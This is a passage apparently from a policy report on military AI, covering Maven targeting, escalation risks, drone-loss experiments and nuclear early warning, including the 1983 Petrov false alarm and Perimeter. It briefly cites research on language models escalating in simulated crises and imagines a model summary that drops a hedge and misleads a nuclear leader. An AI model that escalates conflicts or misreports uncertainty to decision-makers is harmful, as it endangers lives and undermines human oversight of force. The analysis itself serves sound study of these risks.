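| 100 | 3 hours 55 minutes |
| 400 | 55 minutes |
| 1,000 | 19 minutes |
| 3,000 | 3 minutes |

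The staff can judge up to about 690 targets as carefully as before. Beyond that, each additional target leaves less time for every target. Cutting staff also reduces the time per target. Emelia Probasco of Georgetown University reports in *Building the Tech Coalition* (2024) that the 18th Airborne Corps, using Maven, matched the targeting work of the 2003 invasion of Iraq with about 20 people instead of more than 2,000. If an army uses software mainly to save staff, fewer people are left who might notice a mistake.

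The evidence from both wars favours the critics. The Trump administration ordered an overwhelming attack to paralyse Iran's armed forces before they could respond, and officials said this left less time to finalise the targets. Hundreds of new locations were also added to lists of potential targets in the weeks before the attack, according to Newswav's *Old intelligence and AI?*. In Gaza, Abraham's sources described constant pressure to produce more targets. But commanders might have demanded as many strikes without AI, in which case the software gave their staffs extra time.

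More strikes also mean more mistakes, unless the error rate falls just as fast. If 2% of 100 strikes hit the wrong place, there are two mistakes. If software halves the error rate but increases the number of strikes to 1,000, there are ten. A commander may still have good reasons to accept the extra mistakes, for example if the additional strikes destroy missiles that would have killed people elsewhere. The case for accepting them is weak when the target is a building that will still be there the next day.

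Decision support could give people more time if armies also used it to find reasons not to strike. Sorting a target list by the age of each target's latest image would show reviewers where to begin, and it doesn't require AI. Palantir's additions to Maven are a step in this direction, but the company made them only after the school was destroyed.

### Why casualty totals cannot isolate AI's effect

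Gaza's health ministry has counted more than 70,000 deaths in the war but does not separate civilians from fighters. Critics often cite such totals as evidence against AI targeting, though the number of deaths also depends on the weapons used, population density, and how many civilian deaths commanders accept.

In a hypothetical example, an army uses a list produced by software to attack 100 men at home. Ten of the men are not militants, and each strike kills its target and five civilian bystanders. The strikes kill 510 civilians, made up of 500 bystanders and the ten wrongly listed men. With a perfect list of 100 militants, they would still kill 500. If the army had compiled the list by hand and found only 20 militants, the strikes would have killed 100 civilians. The software therefore adds ten civilian deaths if the army would have attacked 100 men anyway, and 410 if it would otherwise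 have attacked 20.

A single strike can also account for much of a year's civilian death toll. CBS News' *U.S. military operations killed 153 civilians last year, Pentagon says* (2026) gives the Pentagon's count of civilian deaths for 2025, which omits strikes on boats in the Caribbean and the Pacific. The missiles that hit the school in Minab killed about as many people in one day. If Central Command had removed the school from its list, the total for 2026 would be very different, even with the same software and the same number of strikes.

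To isolate AI's effect, investigators would need a record of each proposed target, including those that officers refused:

- whether a person or software first proposed it, and with what score, threshold and software version
- the date and source of each piece of intelligence
- when each reviewer opened the file, what else they consulted, and when they decided
- how many civilians the staff expected the strike to harm
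- what an investigation found afterwards

Investigators could then compare similar strikes made with and without AI, such as attacks with the same weapon on buildings in towns. The best comparison would come from units that began using the software at different times for reasons unrelated to the fighting. If 2% of strikes in one group and 4% in the other hit the wrong target, investigators would need about 1,100 strikes in each group to have a good chance of detecting the difference. The American campaign against Iran was large enough for that, but they would have to establish what each missile hit.

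A bill in the House of Representatives would require the Pentagon to give the armed services committee its final report on Minab within 30 days of completing it, The Straits Times reports. A Senate draft would also seek the release of other investigations into civilian harm. These reports could show how Maven handled the school's record. They would not be enough to calculate an error rate, which would also require the same records for strikes that hit the right target.

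## How automation could escalate a crisis

The mistakes in Gaza and Minab happened in wars already under way. In a crisis between states that are not yet fighting, a similar mistake could start a war. A strike that goes as planned could also do so if the opponent believes it is the beginning of a larger attack.

### When striking first looks better than waiting

Crisis stability, the condition in which neither side in a crisis gains by striking first, depends on what each side expects to lose. Suppose war costs a government *a* if it strikes first and *b* if its opponent does, and peace costs nothing. If the government puts the chance of an attack at *p*, waiting costs *p* × *b* on average, while striking costs *a* for certain. The government therefore prefers to strike if

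*p* > *a*/*b*

| Situation | Cost of striking first (*a*) | Cost of being struck first (*b*) | Threshold (*a*/*b*) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both sides' forces are hard to find | 60 | 100 | 60% |
| The opponent's forces become exposed | 30 | 100 | 30% |
| The same change, as the opponent sees it | 60 | 150 | 40% |
| The opponent's forces are exposed, but the government protects its own | 30 | 50 | 60% |

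In the second row, better sensors have exposed the opponent's missile launchers. A first strike would now destroy more of them and leave fewer for retaliation, so *a* falls from 60 to 30 and the threshold from 60% to 30%. The government is now more likely to attack, even though it is no more hostile. The opponent's threshold falls too, because the opponent would lose more by waiting. Each side can see that the other has a stronger reason to strike, so each raises its estimate of *p*.

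A government can undo some of this by protecting its own forces, as in the last row. But if it drives its launchers out of their garages during a crisis, the opponent may think it is preparing to attack.

The model leaves out a good deal. A government that expects to lose the dispute loses something even if it keeps the peace, and if that loss is 10, the 30% threshold drops to 22%. The model also treats the decision as final, although a government can often wait an hour and learn more. Nobody knows the real values of *a* and *b*, so the calculation shows only which changes make a first strike more tempting.

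### Deliberate, inadvertent and accidental escalation

Escalation is deliberate when a government intensifies or widens a fight and expects the opponent to see it that way. NDU Press (2023), the publishing arm of America's National Defense University, describes two other kinds. Escalation is inadvertent when a government acts deliberately but doesn't foresee the effect on its opponent, and accidental when it results from an event that nobody intended.

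An armed drone boat could escalate a crisis in three ways. If its government orders it to sink a patrol vessel as a warning, the escalation is deliberate. If the government orders it only to follow the vessel closely, but the vessel's crew thinks the drone is about to attack and opens fire, the escalation is inadvertent. If the drone's classifier mistakes a fishing boat for a missile boat and the drone fires, the escalation is accidental.

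Real attacks can be hard to classify as deliberate or accidental. *Wargame of Drones* (Lin-Greenberg, 2022) describes how Soviet officers in Cuba deliberately shot down an American aircraft without permission from Moscow during the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962. An autonomous weapon can put a government in a similar position, since the government approves the rules but not the particular shot. The opponent sees only the result and may not believe that a machine made a mistake, especially since a government that had ordered the attack would have good reason to claim the same thing.

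### Less time to decide

The Arms Control Association's *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* warns that AI-enabled warfare will leave less time for human judgment. Commanders under pressure may choose from a list of software-generated responses, which may not include the unusual compromise that would end the crisis. Some Chinese scholars use the term battlefield "singularity" for the point at which combat becomes too fast for people to control, and some Americans call a similar idea "hyperwar". The American think tank CNAS (2021) says that at that point people might lose control over escalation and find it much harder to end a war.

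However, faster software can also give leaders more time. If a missile will arrive in 20 minutes and the staff needs 12 to analyse the warning and prepare options, the leader has eight minutes to decide. If software cuts the staff's work to four minutes, the leader has 16.

The extra minutes can prevent a war. Suppose a leader would strike if the estimated chance of an attack were above 30%, and a report has raised the estimate to 40%. A second check takes ten minutes, and is ten times as likely to find nothing when no attack is coming as when one is. If it finds nothing, the estimate falls to about 6%. The leader has time to wait for that result with 16 minutes to decide, but not with eight.

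Automation shortens decisions mainly when governments use the time it saves to act sooner. Commanders in Gaza and Iran used much of that time to order more strikes. In a crisis, leaders have a stronger reason to wait, because firing first may be the worst mistake they can make, but they can risk waiting only if their forces would survive an attack. Hypersonic and stealthy cruise missiles add to the pressure to act quickly, with or without automation, because they give less warning than older missiles.

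### Automated systems that react to each other

On 6 May 2010, American share prices collapsed and mostly recovered within about half an hour. Schwartz and Horowitz's *Out of the Loop* (2025) puts the loss at around a trillion dollars within minutes. According to American regulators, one investor's program had been selling a very large number of futures contracts regardless of price. Other programs bought these contracts and quickly resold them, often to one another, while others stopped trading. CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability* mentions the fear of a military equivalent, a "flash war".

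In an automated spiral, each side's response triggers the other's. Two warships with automatic guns could not start a war this way, because each gun fires only at objects flying towards its own ship. But a spiral could start if one side patrols with loitering weapons that attack any radar that switches on, while the other side's air defences switch on their radars whenever a drone approaches. The first drone causes a radar to switch on, the radar attracts more drones, and these cause more radars to switch on, so the spiral can continue without needing a human decision after the patrol begins.

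An exchange grows if each response is larger than the act it answers. If each is 20% larger, the tenth response is about six times as large as the original act, and if each is 20% smaller, the tenth is about a tenth as large. Faster responses don't change these sizes, but they leave people less time to step in. People have ten days before the tenth response if responses come once a day, and five minutes if they come every 30 seconds.

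The comparison with the stock market exaggerates the speed of most fighting. A program can trade thousands of times a second, while a drone has to fly to its target and can explode only once. Cyberattacks and jamming are closer to trading in speed. A 2020 article from Japan's Sasakawa Peace Foundation argues that defenders in those fields will have to let software respond by itself because a person would be too slow.

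An automated military escalation would be harder to stop than the market crash. The futures exchange stopped trading for five seconds, prices then began to recover, and stock exchanges later cancelled thousands of trades. Nobody has the authority to pause both sides of a war, and the damage from an explosion can't be undone. A government can set a limit on its own side, for instance by requiring a person's approval after software has launched ten weapons. The opponent could exploit this by attacking with eleven, so a strict limit suits a border patrol better than the defence of a ship.

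### Signals of restraint

States in a crisis often try to show that they want to stop. A ship turns back before it reaches a disputed line, or an air force bombs an empty hangar instead of a full one. Automated systems may miss these signals. A classifier trained to recognise destroyers gives a retreating destroyer the same label as an advancing one, and software that plans attacks may recommend striking while the other side pauses. Johnson, in *Delegating Strategic Decision-Making to Machines* (2022), argues that AI decision support will be fundamentally destabilising because it replaces human empathy, creativity and intuition.

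RAND explored such misunderstandings in a war game for *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020), by Yuna Huh Wong and colleagues. It was set in a future East Asia where China, the United States and America's allies all had large numbers of autonomous systems. The Sasakawa Peace Foundation recounts the moves:

1. China declared that it would impose its will on the region. The United States used a cyberattack to cut a Chinese aircraft carrier off from China's central AI decision-support system, but the carrier was so old-fashioned that this made little difference.
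2. Japan and the United States held an exercise near the Senkaku Islands, which Japan controls and China claims, with their ships' missile defences on fully automatic. China only watched.
3. On the advice of its AI, China sent one destroyer to blockade one Japanese port. The American side was bewildered, and the blockade failed.
4. China turned to unrestricted submarine warfare, and an uncrewed Japanese cargo ship sank.
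5. Japan and the United States sent forces to hunt the submarines, and China shot down their uncrewed aircraft. They then sank a Chinese submarine with a crew on board, causing the first deaths.
6. China fired missiles at the two fleets, which withdrew with damage and casualties. China declared victory, and the American side said it would have considered attacking Chinese carriers next.

RAND concluded that the speed of autonomous systems had led to inadvertent escalation. In the Sasakawa account, confusion and the ease of attacking uncrewed craft seem to have mattered at least as much. China could regard an uncrewed cargo ship and some uncrewed aircraft as low-risk targets, but its opponents saw a series of attacks that they eventually had to answer.

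RAND thought escalation was least likely where people make the decisions and machines do most of the fighting, because people can hold back and losing machines is easier to accept than losing people. It thought escalation was most likely where machines make the decisions and people are in the line of fire. Japan and the United States were closer to the safer arrangement and China to the more dangerous one, so China largely decided when the conflict escalated. A government might therefore see the safer arrangement as a disadvantage.

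The autonomous systems in the game were hypothetical, so their behaviour reflects what people in 2020 expected of such machines. One game also cannot show how often a crisis would go this way. RAND recommended playing more scenarios.

People also misread signals, as the crew of the *Vincennes* did in 1988. In RAND's game, the American side could not make sense of a move suggested by software. A weapon may not need to interpret a signal if leaders understand it and can call the weapon back. Missed signals are therefore most dangerous when a weapon is out of contact, or when a leader relies on a summary that leaves out a signal such as a ship's change of course.

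### Strikes on sensors that also warn of nuclear attack

Some radars and satellites watch for both conventional and nuclear missiles. In a conventional war, an attacker may want to destroy such a radar to get its aircraft through. Doing so could cause inadvertent escalation, because the defender would also lose part of its nuclear warning and might conclude that a nuclear strike is coming.

Target-ranking software could make the mistake more likely. A powerful radar is valuable, easy to identify and unable to move, so it would score highly on nearly any formula that multiplies military value by confidence. Such a formula doesn't measure how the opponent would interpret the loss. The Arms Control Association also warns that autonomous weapons could attack infrastructure connected with nuclear weapons.

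Planners can prevent this by putting such sensors on the no-strike list. Software may apply the list more consistently than tired staff, but only if someone has recorded the radar's nuclear role in the database. The Minab strike showed that a wrong entry can go uncorrected for a long time.

States may also react more calmly than the theory suggests. In May 2024 Ukrainian drones damaged a Russian early-warning radar at Armavir, and Russia did not respond with nuclear weapons. But Ukraine has no nuclear weapons, so Russia had little reason to expect a nuclear strike to follow. Russian leaders might have expected one if American missiles had caused the same damage.

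### Threats that nobody can recall

A threat to use nuclear weapons against another nuclear power is hard to believe, because carrying it out could be suicidal. The strategist Thomas Schelling compared such confrontations to the game of chicken, in which two drivers race towards each other and the first to swerve loses. A driver who visibly throws the steering wheel out of the window can no longer swerve, so the other driver must swerve to avoid a crash. Schwartz and Horowitz asked whether letting a computer control a nuclear launch has the same effect.

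They asked British participants to imagine that Russia invades Estonia, a NATO member, in 2030. Everyone first read a vague warning from Vladimir Putin to NATO not to use missiles or strike aircraft against Russian forces there. Participants then read an explicit threat from Putin to respond to such an attack with at least one nuclear weapon against Britain and other European countries. In one version of the threat, Putin would control the launch, and in the other, an AI system would launch automatically if Russian sensors detected the NATO attack. Members of the public read one version, while members of parliament (MPs) read both in random order.

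| Compared with the same threat under Putin's control, did automation… | 800 members of the public, 2023 | About 1,060 members of the public, 2024 | 117 MPs, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| make nuclear use seem more likely? | Yes, by 12 percentage points | Yes | No clear difference |
| make people less willing to defy the threat? | Yes | No clear difference | Yes, slightly |
| make an accidental launch seem more likely? | Yes, by 13 percentage points | Yes | No clear difference |

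The 2023 version told participants that a computer, rather than Putin, would make the final decision. Schwartz and Horowitz dropped that sentence from the later versions because a real system might well have an override. Without the sentence, the effect was smaller.

The MPs' answers are the most relevant, because MPs have more influence on policy, but they are also the most puzzling. The MPs put the chance of nuclear use at about 39% with or without automation, yet automation made them about nine percentage points less likely to support defying the threat. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that automation may have made the MPs less certain of their estimate, because nobody can bargain with a computer. An automatic launch system may instead have given them a better excuse to back down. The effect may also be smaller than it looks, since only 117 MPs took part and the difference was 0.18 on a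 seven-point scale.

Making the threat explicit had a larger effect than automating it. In the first public sample, 35% thought Russia would probably use a nuclear weapon after the vague warning, and 56% did after an explicit threat, whether or not it was automated. A government that wants to frighten its opponent can therefore get much of the effect from an explicit threat without giving up control.

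The scenario also made automation unusually convincing by stating that British and American intelligence agencies had confirmed that the system was on. In reality, a government could announce such a system and leave it off, or secretly keep a way to stop it, and its opponents would know that this was possible. A government that did give up the means to stop a launch would suffer from any false alarm as much as its opponents would. Schwartz and Horowitz oppose such systems, but warn that some governments may find them tempting.

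### Better warning

RAND observed in its study of strategic competition that research on military AI focuses more on risks than on opportunities. But some uses of AI could make a first strike less likely, especially by showing a frightened government that no attack is coming.

Suppose that in 35 of 100 similar crises, the opponent is about to attack. A government that strikes first whenever it puts the chance of an attack above 30%, and has no further information, would strike first in all 100. Now suppose it has a warning system that detects preparations in 90% of the crises where an attack is coming and wrongly reports them in 10% of the others. The system reports nothing in about 62 crises. The chance of an attack in those is below 6%, so the government waits, which avoids about 58 unnecessary wars. In six or seven crises, a false alarm still leads the government to attack an opponent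 that was not planning to attack, and in three or four, the system misses a real attack.

Better warning can also discourage an attacker. Lin-Greenberg describes a proposal called "deterrence by detection", in which drones watch an opponent's forces so that they can't mobilise unnoticed. This makes a surprise attack less likely to succeed and gives the defender time to prepare. The objection is that the same drones may find missile launchers, which lowers the threshold for a first strike.

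RUSI's *AI Will Not Start Nuclear War* suggests that leaders could also use AI before a crisis begins, running many simulated crises to see where escalation tends to get out of control and where they can contain it. This could discourage them from relying on one simple idea of how a war would go. It could also make them overconfident if the simulations all share a mistaken assumption.

### Losing a drone instead of a crew

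In October 2015 Turkey shot down a Russian drone that had entered its airspace, and Russia publicly ignored the incident. A month later Turkey shot down a crewed Russian jet, and Russia bombed Turkish-backed rebels and supply convoys in Syria. In 2019 Iran destroyed an American naval drone worth $130 million. The United States responded with a cyberattack, and President Trump said it would have made "a big, big difference" if somebody had been on board.

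Lin-Greenberg tested this pattern on 28 people with military experience, randomly divided into seven teams. Each team had 30 minutes to advise an American commander after a fictional country had shot down an American reconnaissance aircraft over an ally's territory. Four teams learned that the aircraft was a Predator drone, while the other three learned that it was crewed and that all four people on board had died.

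The other three teams all recommended a military strike, while none of the four drone teams did. If the type of aircraft had made no difference, and three of the seven teams were going to recommend strikes anyway, the chance of this exact split would have been 1 in 35. The drone teams suggested diplomatic protests, fighter escorts for later flights or a show of force, and some of their members joked about the loss. Two of the other teams wanted to send troops across the border to recover the bodies.

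Anger was only part of the reason for the difference. The drone teams also worried that ignoring the attack would invite more, but thought a strike was too dangerous a response to the loss of a machine. Lin-Greenberg then surveyed 158 American officers and again found that they preferred milder responses to the loss of a drone than to the loss of a crewed aircraft, even when the pilot had survived.

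The games had no opposing team, and the players were American military personnel, not elected leaders who answer to voters. Because a pilot on the ground flies the Predator, the result concerns the absence of a crew on board and provides little evidence about weapons that choose their own targets.

Restraint after a loss may also encourage more incidents. UNIDIR (2023), the United Nations' disarmament research institute, warns that armed drones may make governments more willing to use force because doing so seems less risky. In another of Lin-Greenberg's war games, players were more willing to shoot down a rival's drones. If ten incidents a year each have a 2% chance of leading to war, the yearly risk of war is 18%. If drones reduce the chance per incident to 0.5% but increase the number of incidents to 50, the yearly risk is 22%. Repeated losses may also exhaust a government's patience,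 as happened in RAND's game.

RAND also found that crewed forces may deter better than uncrewed ones. This fits Lin-Greenberg's result, because an opponent that expects a mild response to the loss of a drone has less reason not to attack one. A government could use drones for routine patrols, where it wants to avoid a fight, and station people where it wants to show that an attack would bring a serious response.

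### Incidents in 2025 and 2026

In June 2025 Ukraine attacked Russian bombers, some of them nuclear-capable. The attack came closer than most incidents to what theorists of escalation fear, but people directed it, and Russia did not respond with nuclear weapons. In May 2025 India and Pakistan, both nuclear powers, attacked each other with drones and missiles for four days before agreeing to stop. Drones gave both governments another way to attack, but people made the main decisions to strike and to stop.

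In September 2025 about 20 Russian drones entered Polish airspace. NATO aircraft shot some down, and Poland requested consultations with its allies instead of attacking Russia. This response fits Lin-Greenberg's findings, though Poland had many other reasons to avoid a war. The drone that struck the petrol station in Zaporizhzhia in July 2026 may have chosen its own aim point, but the war was already more than four years old.

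None of these incidents shows automated systems escalating a crisis beyond what leaders intended. That is weak evidence that it can't happen, because few weapons yet select targets without a person, and armed forces rarely publish their near misses. Simulated crises can't yet provide the missing evidence, because researchers still disagree about why language models escalate in some games and not in others (League and Dawson, 2026, *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*).

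## AI in nuclear warning and command

A false warning of nuclear attack could be the most harmful mistake a military computer can make, because a leader who believes it may have only minutes to decide whether to fire back. Computers have contributed to false warnings since the Cold War, so there is a record of how the computers fail and how people respond.

### From alarm to launch order

Podvig (2025), in *Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents*, describes how the Soviet Union planned to respond to a missile attack:

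1. Satellites or radars detect missiles, and a computer raises an alarm and grades it as a single target, a group or a massive launch.
2. Officers at the command centres of the early-warning army and the Air Defence Forces assess the alarm and pass it to the General Staff. Some alarms probably go there automatically.
3. The General Staff's duty officer sets up a conference call with the political leader, the defence minister and the chief of the General Staff.
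4. If they agree, they send a preliminary command, which switches on the links that carry a launch order. In peacetime the missile forces are physically unable to carry out such an order.
5. The General Staff waits for proof of the attack, normally nuclear explosions on Soviet territory.
6. The leaders decide whether to launch.

A state launches on warning if it skips the fifth step and fires before any warhead explodes. The United States keeps this option, and its president alone can authorise a launch. Soviet planners considered launching on warning and rejected it. They could wait because they needed few of their weapons to survive an attack. One document assumed that only about 15% of mobile launchers would survive, and that these could still destroy 80 American targets. Russia's published doctrine has mentioned launching on warning since 2020, but Podvig thinks this may be meant to keep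 opponents uncertain and that the procedure has probably changed little.

Soviet radars could give up to 15 minutes' warning, and satellites perhaps 30, according to *False alarm, nuclear danger* (Forden, Podvig and Postol, 2000). Governments don't publish how long each later step takes, so the other figures here are assumptions.

| Minutes | Radar gives the alarm | Satellites give the alarm |
|---|---|---|
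| Warning before impact | 15 | 30 |
| Officers assess the alarm | 3 | 3 |
| Officers reach and brief the leaders | 3 | 3 |
| Crews receive the order and launch | 5 | 5 |
| Left for the decision | 4 | 19 |

If leaders want radar to confirm the attack, they lose much of the satellites' advantage and have at most ten minutes to decide, even if officers brief them while they wait. Podvig now argues that satellites could confirm an attack but could not give Soviet leaders more time to decide. A missile from a submarine near the coast could arrive in about 11 minutes, which is how long the other steps take, so leaders would have no time to decide.

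### Where AI could enter

Software could help at many points in this process, and its errors would not be equally dangerous.

| Where | Possible use | What an error could do | Time to correct it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maintenance | Predict which part of a bomber will fail | Ground an aircraft or miss a fault | Days or weeks |
| Planning | Match weapons with targets | Offer the leader a plan based on a wrong assumption | Months in peacetime, minutes in a crisis |
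| Communication | Route messages around damaged links | Delay an order, including an order to stop | Minutes |
| Warning | Tell missile launches from fires and sunlight | Report a false attack or miss a real one | Minutes |
| Assessment | Combine alarms with other intelligence | Make a false alarm look plausible | Minutes |
| Launch | Send the order when set conditions are met | Start a nuclear war | None |

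An error in assessment may be harder to catch than one in warning. Officers can check a satellite's alarm against radar, but no sensor measures whether the opponent intends to attack.

### The false alarm of September 1983

Tension between the Soviet Union and the West was high in the autumn of 1983. In 1981 the KGB had announced an intelligence effort to detect preparations for a Western nuclear attack, with the aim of striking first (National Security Archive, 2018). On 1 September 1983 a Soviet fighter shot down a South Korean airliner with 269 people on board.

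Shortly after midnight on 26 September, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was in charge of the command centre for the Soviet Union's early-warning satellites, south of Moscow. The satellite system had formally entered service nine months earlier. Its computer reported a missile launch from the United States, then four more. Petrov's crew checked the equipment and software and found no fault. But the operators could also look at the satellite's picture, and it did not confirm the launches. Petrov reported to the early-warning army's command centre that the alarm was false.

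His reasons were that he thought a surprise attack unlikely even then, expected a real one to involve far more than five missiles, and knew the new system was unreliable. Physics Today's *Nuclear false alarm* adds that ground radar, which would have picked up the missiles minutes later, showed nothing unusual.

Forden and his co-authors think sunlight caused the alarm. The satellite watched the American missile fields at a shallow angle, so that the atmosphere would absorb most of the natural infrared light. That night the sun, the satellite and a missile base in Montana lined up. High clouds, above most of the absorbing air, probably reflected sunlight into the sensor, where it looked like the hot gas from a rocket. The official investigation reportedly blamed software that misread the signal in difficult lighting. The following year, the Soviet Union apparently began watching the same fields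 from a second angle.

According to Podvig, the computer had apparently already sent the alarm to the General Staff before Petrov gave his assessment. This conflicts with the popular version, in which Petrov prevented a nuclear war by keeping the alarm to himself, and with his later account, repeated by the Arms Control Association, that he refused to pass it to Moscow. Nothing suggests that the General Staff was preparing to act, and at most it would have sent the preliminary command. Podvig's version fits the known procedure better, though it rests largely on memoirs and interviews because almost no documents are available. Petrov made the right judgement under pressure, but the Soviet practice of waiting for explosions probably gave more protection.

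People caused other false alarms. In January 1978 the commander of a Soviet radar site ran its computer in training mode to show the system to a visiting party official, without telling his superiors. Every higher command centre received a warning of a Chinese attack. The early-warning army cancelled the warning about seven minutes before the supposed impact. In an American case usually dated to 1979, software that simulated an attack got into the live warning system. The Arms Control Association retells the account of Zbigniew Brzezinski, President Carter's national security adviser, who was told that 2,200 missiles were on their way. He was a minute from calling Carter to recommend retaliation when he learned of the mistake.

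In the mid-1970s, a technical fault sent about thirty Soviet missile command centres an automatic order to go on alert. Only one obeyed, because officers at the others recognised the order as a mistake. Software that carried out every valid order would have put all of them on alert.

### Perimeter, the "Dead Hand"

Under the Soviet plan to wait, the first warheads might kill everyone who could order retaliation. The Perimeter system, one answer to this risk, used special rockets to transmit the launch order directly to missile silos, bypassing the command centres in between. According to Podvig, the preliminary command could also authorise a reserve command post to order a launch, but only after the post confirmed that nuclear explosions had taken place and that both the leadership and the General Staff's central command post were lost.

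Nobody outside the Russian armed forces knows how much freedom the post's operators had. In the "Dead Hand" version, the system would launch automatically once the conditions were met. Soviet documents show that officials discussed such a mode in the 1980s. They would have switched it on during a period of threat, after notifying the opponent. The idea did not get enough support, and the documents indicate that the system never operated this way. A book extract in Engadget's *Hitting the Books* and the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation also describe a person in a bunker who would make the decision. The Center writes that Perimeter is still in operation, but its present settings are secret.

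Perimeter is automated, but known accounts describe a system that follows fixed conditions and does not learn from data. It may have made an early launch less tempting, because leaders who trusted it to retaliate could wait for proof of an attack. A fully automatic version would have removed the last person who could notice that the sensors were wrong.

### What an alarm means in a crisis

How much a leader should trust an alarm depends on how likely an attack was beforehand. Suppose a warning system detects 99% of attacks and, on a day without an attack, has a 1 in 10,000 chance of raising a false alarm, which means about one false alarm every 27 years. Suppose also that the chance of an attack on an ordinary day is one in a million. A million such days would bring, on average, one attack, which the system would almost certainly detect, and about 100 false alarms. The chance that any one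 of these alarms is real is therefore about 1%.

Now suppose a crisis has raised the chance of an attack to 1% a day. Over 10,000 such days, the system detects 99 of the 100 attacks and raises about one false alarm in the 9,900 days without an attack. The same alarm now has a 99% chance of being real.

| Chance of an attack that day | After a satellite alarm | If radar then detects nothing |
|---|---|---|
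| 1 in 1,000,000 | 1% | 0.01% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 50% | 1% |
| 1 in 100 | 99% | 50% |

The last column assumes that the radar is as good as the satellites and that its errors are independent of theirs.

If the chance of an attack really is 1%, people who believe the alarm will be right 99 times out of 100. But the 1% is a guess by frightened people. If the true figure is 1 in 10,000, they will be 99% sure of an alarm that is as likely to be false as true. A crisis also removes some of the reasons for doubt. Petrov could tell himself that nobody attacks without warning, but an officer whose country is already exchanging fire with the opponent cannot. Even when radar shows nothing, a leader may be unwilling to risk the remaining 50% chance that the attack is real.

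The assumed false-alarm rate is also generous. Podvig describes three serious Soviet false alarms between January 1978 and September 1983, about one every 700 days, and writes that other false alarms reached the General Staff with some regularity. At a rate of one every 700 days, an alarm in the crisis would have an 87% chance of being real. Soviet operators knew that their equipment was unreliable, which made them less likely to believe its alarms.

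### Testing a warning system without an attack

Nobody can check the 99% detection rate against experience, because no country has suffered a nuclear missile attack. Developers can train software on test launches and space rockets, but these usually go up one at a time, often from known sites and after an announcement. Developers need simulations to train the software to detect a large attack. The software may then learn features found only in the simulations, and miss a real attack that looks different because the opponent uses a new missile or jams the sensors.

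The false-alarm rate is easier to measure, but measuring it takes a long time. To be 95% confident that it is below 1 in 10,000 a day, a government would need about 30,000 days, or 82 years, without a false alarm. Replaying old recordings is faster, but only tests conditions that someone has recorded. The reflection that caused the Soviet satellite's false alarm required a particular alignment of sun, clouds and orbit, close to the equinox.

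Experience does help. By 2000, the Russians had spent more than 15 years collecting data on natural phenomena that could confuse their sensors, according to Forden and his co-authors. Records of what happened in the command centres are poorer. *Nuclear weapons, AI, and the June 1980 US false alarms* (2023) notes that accounts of those incidents differ, even though the United States has declassified many of the documents.

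### China, India and the United States

In February 2026 the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) published *AI in Chinese, Indian and US Nuclear Postures, Norms and Systems* (Saalman, 2026), a survey of AI in nuclear forces based on open sources. Saalman found that the United States publishes by far the most on the subject, China less and India very little.

In China, a nuclear launch order would most likely go straight from the Central Military Commission, the top military authority, to the launch units. China is thought to be building a network of radars and warning satellites, and researchers at its Air Force Early Warning Academy have reportedly used AI to predict the course of hypersonic weapons, which can manoeuvre in flight. Saalman expects AI to help China's missile force sift through data faster. Chinese officials have said little about which steps of a nuclear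 decision people would control.

In India, only a Political Council chaired by the prime minister can authorise the use of nuclear weapons. Indian diplomats refused to discuss AI and nuclear weapons with Saalman. The clearest evidence of AI use is in manufacturing. In February 2025, the director of a government laboratory said the laboratory was using AI to streamline the production of missiles, some of them nuclear-capable.

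American examples include drones that inspect the surface of B-52 bombers and AI for maintaining the nuclear stockpile. The air force also lists communications equipment for nuclear command among the systems that could use AI. In March 2025 General Anthony Cotton, then head of U.S. Strategic Command, told the Senate that his command would use AI to "enable and accelerate human decision-making" and would keep a person in the loop for the decision to use nuclear weapons.

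Saalman's evidence is strongest for the less dangerous uses, such as maintenance and production. Many of the other entries come from press and industry reports and show only that a system may contain AI or could benefit from it. Image-processing software on a fighter that can carry a nuclear bomb has little to do with a decision to launch. But the lack of evidence about AI in Chinese or Indian warning systems is not very reassuring, because both countries would probably keep any such use secret.

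### How AI elsewhere could mislead a nuclear leader

Jack Shanahan, a retired American general who set up Project Maven, worries less about a computer launching missiles than about AI outside the nuclear system. Shanahan (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*, argues that automatic launch is a well-understood danger and relatively easy to prohibit, but that it is much harder to trace how conventional sensors, intelligence reports and chatbots affect what a leader believes. The U.S. Air Force alone has more than 100 systems for nuclear command, control and communications, and many others feed information into them.

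AI could change the outcome of a false alarm even if the warning system contains no AI and a person makes the decision. In a hypothetical case, a classifier on a reconnaissance drone mistakes ten fuel tankers leaving a base for mobile launchers. An intelligence report says that ten launchers are probably moving. A language model summarises the report and drops the word "probably", and a staff officer who receives both the report and the summary counts them as two sources. The leader's estimate of the chance of an attack rises from 1 in 10,000 to 1%. If the warning system then raises a false alarm, the leader will be 99% sure of an attack instead of 50%.

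Shanahan describes what could happen and gives no real case. People can also distort a leader's understanding of events without AI. The KGB's search for signs of a Western attack relied on human agents, who could supply alarming reports because their superiors had asked for them. Shanahan accepts that some of the effects may not differ much from those before AI, and warns against instinctively dismissing a machine's output. But AI adds a problem of scale, because many offices may use the same model and repeat its mistake in reports that look independent.

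Shanahan wants officials to disclose any use of generative AI, such as chatbots, in assessments that help to prepare nuclear options. Disclosure would help only if someone had time to act on it, and he says that in a crisis there may be none. Staff would therefore need to trace each claim to its original sensor or agent before a crisis, so that they could tell whether two reports came from separate sources or the same one.

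Shanahan also wrote in September 2025 that there was no evidence that any nuclear state intended to put AI directly into its nuclear command systems. This is hard to reconcile with Cotton's testimony about "adopting AI/ML into the nuclear systems architecture" (ML is machine learning). The two men may have meant different things, since software that sorts data for a commander is a less direct use of AI than software that evaluates an alarm.

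### The case for AI support

Supporters expect AI to prevent human errors and to detect attacks earlier, which would give leaders more time to decide. Saalman cites a Chinese academic who argues that AI could reduce misjudgements by making early warning more reliable. Shanahan agrees that more consistent detection could be stabilising, but thinks the risks probably outweigh the benefits if AI greatly speeds up nuclear decisions or reduces people's role in them.

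Some past errors look easy for software to catch. In 1978, it could have flagged that the radar computer was in training mode. In January 1995, a Russian radar detected a Norwegian research rocket and apparently raised an alarm, probably because the operators had not received Norway's advance notice. Software could compare every detection with a list of announced launches, though this depends more on a reliable list than on AI.

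Petrov's reasoning would be harder to automate. A rule to ignore warnings of five or fewer missiles would have given the right answer in 1983, but an opponent who discovered the rule could start a war by firing five missiles at the leadership.

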